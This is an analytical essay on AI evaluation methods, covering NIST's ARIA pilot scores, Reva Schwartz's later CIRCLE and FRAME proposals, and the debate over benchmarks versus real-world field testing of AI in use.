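The 0.00 score was for whether the application had revealed spoilers, the subject of the scenario. Annotators who read the field-testing dialogues scored guardrail violations at 3.26. The scores may differ because someone who hasn't watched a series might not recognise a spoiler. The pilot plan had listed the gap between what people are exposed to and what they notice as something to measure. This gap is visible near the bottom of the tree but not in the top score.

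Some items barely distinguish between applications. The item on superfluous information scored 4.69 for all three in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. It seems unlikely that three applications with different models and tasks would be so alike, so the item probably does not pick up real differences. It still affects the totals, raising the annotators' field-testing average for the meal planner from 2.92 to 3.56.

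The largest gap for Schwartz's work on bias is that the published CoRIx trees cover only validity and reliability. The design document had proposed four dimensions of risk for the pilot, including fairness and harmful bias. The Meal Planner scenario was supposed to address unequal performance, but its score of 6.30 does not compare groups. If an application served most people well but repeatedly failed those who keep kosher, the median of all testers' answers might not show it. Nineteen field testers would also be too few to divide into groups.

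It is also uncertain whether the proxies work. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that each evaluation series would have to establish how well the scenarios approximate the underlying risks. One check would be to test the same applications on television plots and on invented medical records, and see whether those that leak one also leak the other. The results might differ, because developers put a lot of work into stopping models from giving out dangerous information and presumably much less into protecting the endings of television dramas. An application could therefore do badly on the proxy and well on the real risk.

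NIST plans to address several of these problems. In the pilot, the team decided which questions counted towards validity only after testing, and in future NIST intends to decide this while designing them. It is also considering giving some items more weight than others, and is working on ways to include uncertainty, cover more contexts and compare trees statistically. Greenberg and colleagues add that CoRIx has yet to be formally validated. Better statistics would make the scores easier to interpret, but would not show that spoilers are a good substitute for medical records in testing.

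### ARIA after Schwartz

Schwartz had moved to Civitaas Insights before NIST published the results, and she has continued this work in two later projects, CIRCLE and FRAME. She is not among the eight authors of the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which came out in November 2025, but it cites the pilot plan and the design document, and she is first author of both. She is not an author of the measurement-trees paper either, but Greenberg and colleagues thank her, Gabriella Waters and Jon Fiscus for "their influential contributions". She can therefore take credit for leading the program and its design, but the reported results and the formal mathematics of the trees are other people's work.

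The program has moved more slowly than she and her co-authors planned. They scheduled testing for September and October 2024, a results workshop for February 2025 and the first full evaluation for spring 2025. In June 2026 NIST's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only documents from the pilot and the November 2024 workshop.

According to NIST, ARIA partly fulfilled an assignment in the 2023 executive order that also led to the Generative AI Profile. The order has since been rescinded, but NIST (2026) still included ARIA among its current work in a March 2026 presentation. Under the original plan, developers would submit applications and NIST would supply the testers, annotators and scoring. The presentation instead described ARIA as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems.

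The newest ARIA publication is the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST's publications page for Razvan Amironesei, who co-wrote the pilot report, dates to 18 September 2026. According to its abstract, the manual outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. Its seven authors include Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's information access division, and five people who co-wrote the pilot report, but not Schwartz.

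Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. According to its article *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, future versions will let agencies and industries tailor robustness scores to their own risk tolerances. This would make ARIA useful to more organisations, but it would also bring back a weakness of the AI RMF. For example, a landlord could give little weight to the test on which a rental-screening tool does worst, and applicants would have to see the weights as well as the score to find out.

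## Work after NIST: evaluating AI in real use

Schwartz appears to have left NIST between December 2024 and May 2025. On 15 December 2024 she gave a talk about ARIA, *Real World Matters*, at a machine-learning workshop, and the accompanying biography still listed her at the agency. Her first post for Civitaas Insights, *Contextual Awareness is All You Need*, is dated 5 May 2025 in the firm's newsletter archive. In it she describes herself as a former civil servant but gives no reason for the move.

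Schwartz founded Civitaas with Gabriella Waters, who had worked with her on ARIA. Humane Intelligence, then headed by the researcher Rumman Chowdhury, was incubating the firm. Civitaas sells what it calls "testing-as-a-service", so it has a commercial interest in persuading organisations that benchmarks are not enough. Schwartz had made much the same argument at NIST, before she had that interest.

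### Outputs and their consequences

Schwartz set out the argument in *Reality Check*, a May 2025 position paper with 19 co-authors (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025). *Reality Check* distinguishes an AI system's immediate outputs from its secondary effects, which are the longer-term consequences of people using those outputs. For a workplace chatbot, the accuracy of an answer concerns outputs, while secondary effects could include employees no longer checking its answers or losing a skill because they no longer practise it.

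Many decisions depend on secondary effects. Suppose two chatbots each invent facts in 5% of their answers. Users of one usually notice something is wrong, while users of the other copy the answers into their work. The chatbots would get the same score on a benchmark, but an employer should strongly prefer the first. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Schwartz made this point about invented facts and described a "mismatch" between the many questions people have about AI and the few that evaluators test.

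In the same interview, she similarly warned against reducing bias to "a single disparate-impact statistic", such as the 0.70 ratio in the rental example. She wants organisations to ask whom a bias affects, in what setting and with what consequences, and to keep asking after release. She also said that nobody knows an organisation's context better than the people inside it. That claim may overlook what outsiders such as rejected rental applicants know, though she said later in the interview that affected communities should help decide what to measure.

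Schwartz and her co-authors want evaluators to combine benchmarks with red teaming and field testing. Field testers would measure how often the failures found by red teamers occur in ordinary use. The tests would involve hundreds or thousands of people and would run over several sessions because habits take days or weeks to form. Social scientists would help define what to measure and interpret what people did.

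This approach also reflects Schwartz's training as a linguist. Prescriptive grammar sets out how people should speak, while descriptive grammar records how they do speak. In *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, an August 2025 newsletter post, Schwartz argues that AI evaluation is mostly prescriptive and needs to become more descriptive.

### CIRCLE: from a worry to a measurement

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) turns the argument into a six-stage procedure: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. It illustrates the stages with a classroom chatbot. The paper is from a 2026 conference whose proceedings are dated 2027.

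In the Contextualize stage, evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what they hope for and fear from the chatbot. They can also use a language model to search curricula and policies for concerns that people overlooked. The main worry in the example is over-reliance, which the evaluators turn into a construct, a named concept they can measure through indicators. The construct is that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgment. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, present this stage as a way to inform the decision whether to deploy a system.

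In the Identify step, the evaluators make the construct specific enough to test. They decide to look for changes in how teachers review material and how often teachers leave decisions to the chatbot, then design classroom tasks that would reveal those changes.

In the Represent stage, they run the trial with teachers from different schools who vary in seniority and experience with AI. They may also recruit people who do not use AI and give their responses extra weight, so that the results do not reflect only enthusiasts. Automated tests can run on the same system alongside the trial.

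In Compare, evaluators connect the data to the construct. One indicator is how often a teacher checks an AI-generated quiz against the required learning outcomes. The evaluators examine this alongside chatbot transcripts, students' quiz results and records of what the teacher did next.

In the Learn stage, evaluators discuss the findings with participants and report them in plain language. A school might respond by requiring teachers to approve every quiz. In the Extend stage, evaluators track whether reliance grows and what happens to students' learning over the longer term. They monitor individuals, classrooms, schools and the whole district, and can revise the construct based on the results.

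The step from indicator to construct is the hardest to get right. A teacher might check nine out of ten quizzes in September and only four in January. The teacher may have become over-reliant, or may have learned that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes and found a better use for the time. To tell which, evaluators would need to know how many of the unchecked quizzes contained errors. This means measuring outputs, so even a study of secondary effects requires the kind of information that benchmarks try to provide.

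The classroom is only an illustration. Schwartz and her co-authors report no trial of CIRCLE in a school or anywhere else.

### FRAME and user entropy

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) is meant to carry out this kind of evaluation on a large scale. It grew out of a working group that Humane Intelligence launched in 2024 and is based at Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI. The white paper *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) explains the design.

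Their central concept is "user entropy", Waters's term for variation in how people phrase requests to AI, interpret its answers and fit them into their work. A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. Evaluators often treat variation among users as noise, whereas FRAME is meant to measure it. The white paper gives no formula for user entropy, so nobody can yet calculate whether one workplace has more of it than another.

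In FRAME's testing sandbox, one of its two main components, large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report what happened, including when they became confused, ignored the system or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios. FRAME would score both sets of results twice, once by methods grounded in human observation and once with a language model as judge. Comparing the panels with the scripted sessions, and the two kinds of scoring with each other, would show what scripted tests and automated judges miss. A transport company, for example, could use the results to decide which routing decisions still need a dispatcher.

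The other component, the metrics hub, would turn the results into six families of indicators:

- how much people use a system
- how it changes their tasks, including rework and over-reliance
- how well it works for different groups
- early signs of harm
- its value to an organisation
- its longer-term effects on culture and society

The indicators for different groups would be especially relevant to Schwartz's work on bias, because ARIA's published scores do not compare groups.

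These are still proposals. Schwartz and Waters deliberately leave out precise formulas and say that FRAME will publish metrics as it validates them. Virginia State University's *FRAME* page listed no trial results or indicators on 21 November 2026, and FRAME appears to have published none by December 2026.

Organisations can pay to sponsor trials, commission specialised panels or license data. According to the white paper, sponsors can propose questions but have no control over methods, analysis or publication, which follow the university's policies. These rules protect FRAME from its sponsors, but not necessarily from the interests of Civitaas, which manages it. Schwartz is FRAME's director. Waters is its institutional sponsoring director and, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)* page, the first director of the center that hosts it. In the white paper,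 FRAME promises strong conflict-of-interest protections but describes only the rules for sponsors.

### Benchmarks or real-world tests?

Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeat, and their results are easy to compare. A developer can put the same questions to every new version of a model and quickly see whether it has improved. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and her colleagues credit benchmarking with major advances in AI, and she does not want to abolish it. FRAME's founders present their indicators as an addition to benchmarks.

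Evaluators can also fix some of the faults that *Reality Check* identifies. One is contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. In July 2026 NIST launched a program, AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the program will grade models on exclusive data, which should make contamination less likely. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. Test questions that models haven't seen make a benchmark more trustworthy, but they don't show what people do with the answers.

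In *Human Subjects Research*, Waters makes a stronger claim than the position paper does, calling research with human participants "the only way" to get beyond laboratory benchmarks and establish whether AI benefits people. This seems too strong, since an organisation can also learn from complaints, error records and other evidence it already collects.

Comparability is a harder problem for real-world testing. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, a paper from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) note that many evaluations are tailored to one organisation, which makes true comparisons very difficult. They also observe that AI often performs worse in use than in the laboratory, which supports Schwartz's position. They propose a more consistent way to write test scenarios. They used a language model to generate 107 scenarios from six uses of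 AI in financial services, and had people review them at each stage. FRAME also plans to use shared scenarios, but the more it standardises them, the more local variation it may lose.

Another objection is cost. Schwartz and her co-authors acknowledge that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated testing and may be beyond many teams working alone, but they argue that it produces more valid evidence. FRAME would address the expense by sharing the cost of panels and equipment among many organisations.

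A cheaper option is to test the model first and involve people only if the results justify it. Carnegie Mellon University's AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC), a research center run with NIST, takes this approach. The screening test itself needs checking, because a poor one could reject a useful system. ARIA's meal planner did much worse in scripted testing than in field testing, so a strict screen might have stopped it before anyone used it.

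Recruited panelists may also behave differently from real users, since a panelist who accepts a bad lesson plan does not have to teach it. CIRCLE requires evaluators to tell participants about a system's known faults, and FRAME has panelists annotate their own interactions. There are good reasons for both practices, but they could make people unusually careful and lead evaluators to underestimate over-reliance.

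Schwartz and Waters reply that FRAME can recruit specialists, such as nurses, and recreate their working conditions without using an employer's private data. This would make the tasks more realistic, though panelists still wouldn't face the real consequences of a mistake. Comparing their behaviour with records from a real workplace would be a good check, but the white paper reports no such comparison. This check is especially important because FRAME plans to use panel data to build simulated users, which would reproduce any unrealistic behaviour in the panels.

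Even with realistic users, it is difficult to tell which effects come from the AI. Suppose average test scores rise from 70 to 74 in schools that adopt a chatbot, and from 70 to 73 in similar schools that do not. Subtracting the change in the comparison schools gives

(74 − 70) − (73 − 70) = 1

The estimated effect is one point, not four. CIRCLE recommends this kind of design, a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that researchers did not assign at random. The estimate is sound only if both groups of schools would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. They might not have, because schools that choose a chatbot may also have keener teachers or more money. *Reality Check* calls for randomisation in field tests, which would help, but some effects take years to appear, and it would be hard to keep schools in randomly assigned groups for that long.

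### Are social impacts under-evaluated?

Independent research partly supports Schwartz's claim that evaluators neglect social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them from third parties. They scored how detailed the reporting was, from 0 to 3, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

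Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party studies on each subject, but gave a developer's report a zero on any subject it omitted. The scores measure how much detail evaluators published, so they do not show whether the tests were good or whether developers ran others in private. Even so, 0.77 is low, and developers' reporting on bias has declined over time. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate.

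This is only indirect evidence about secondary effects, because Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society that depend on how organisations deploy a model. Their findings also suggest that better methods would not be enough, because developers could test for many of the missing subjects without observing users. The same interviewee said that evaluations often run only when they help sell a product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. In the CIRCLE paper, Schwartz and her co-authors likewise acknowledge that institutions' incentives will have to change.

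Some researchers have studied secondary effects. The CIRCLE paper cites a field experiment on AI and teamwork and a study that followed a software organisation from 2023 to 2025. Schwartz and Waters describe another workplace study, in which employees using AI took on a wider range of tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented. A benchmark would have missed this, but the researchers found it without CIRCLE or FRAME. However, such studies rarely use common measures, so a manager elsewhere would struggle to judge whether the same would happen to their own staff. FRAME's shared scenarios and indicators are meant to address this narrower problem.
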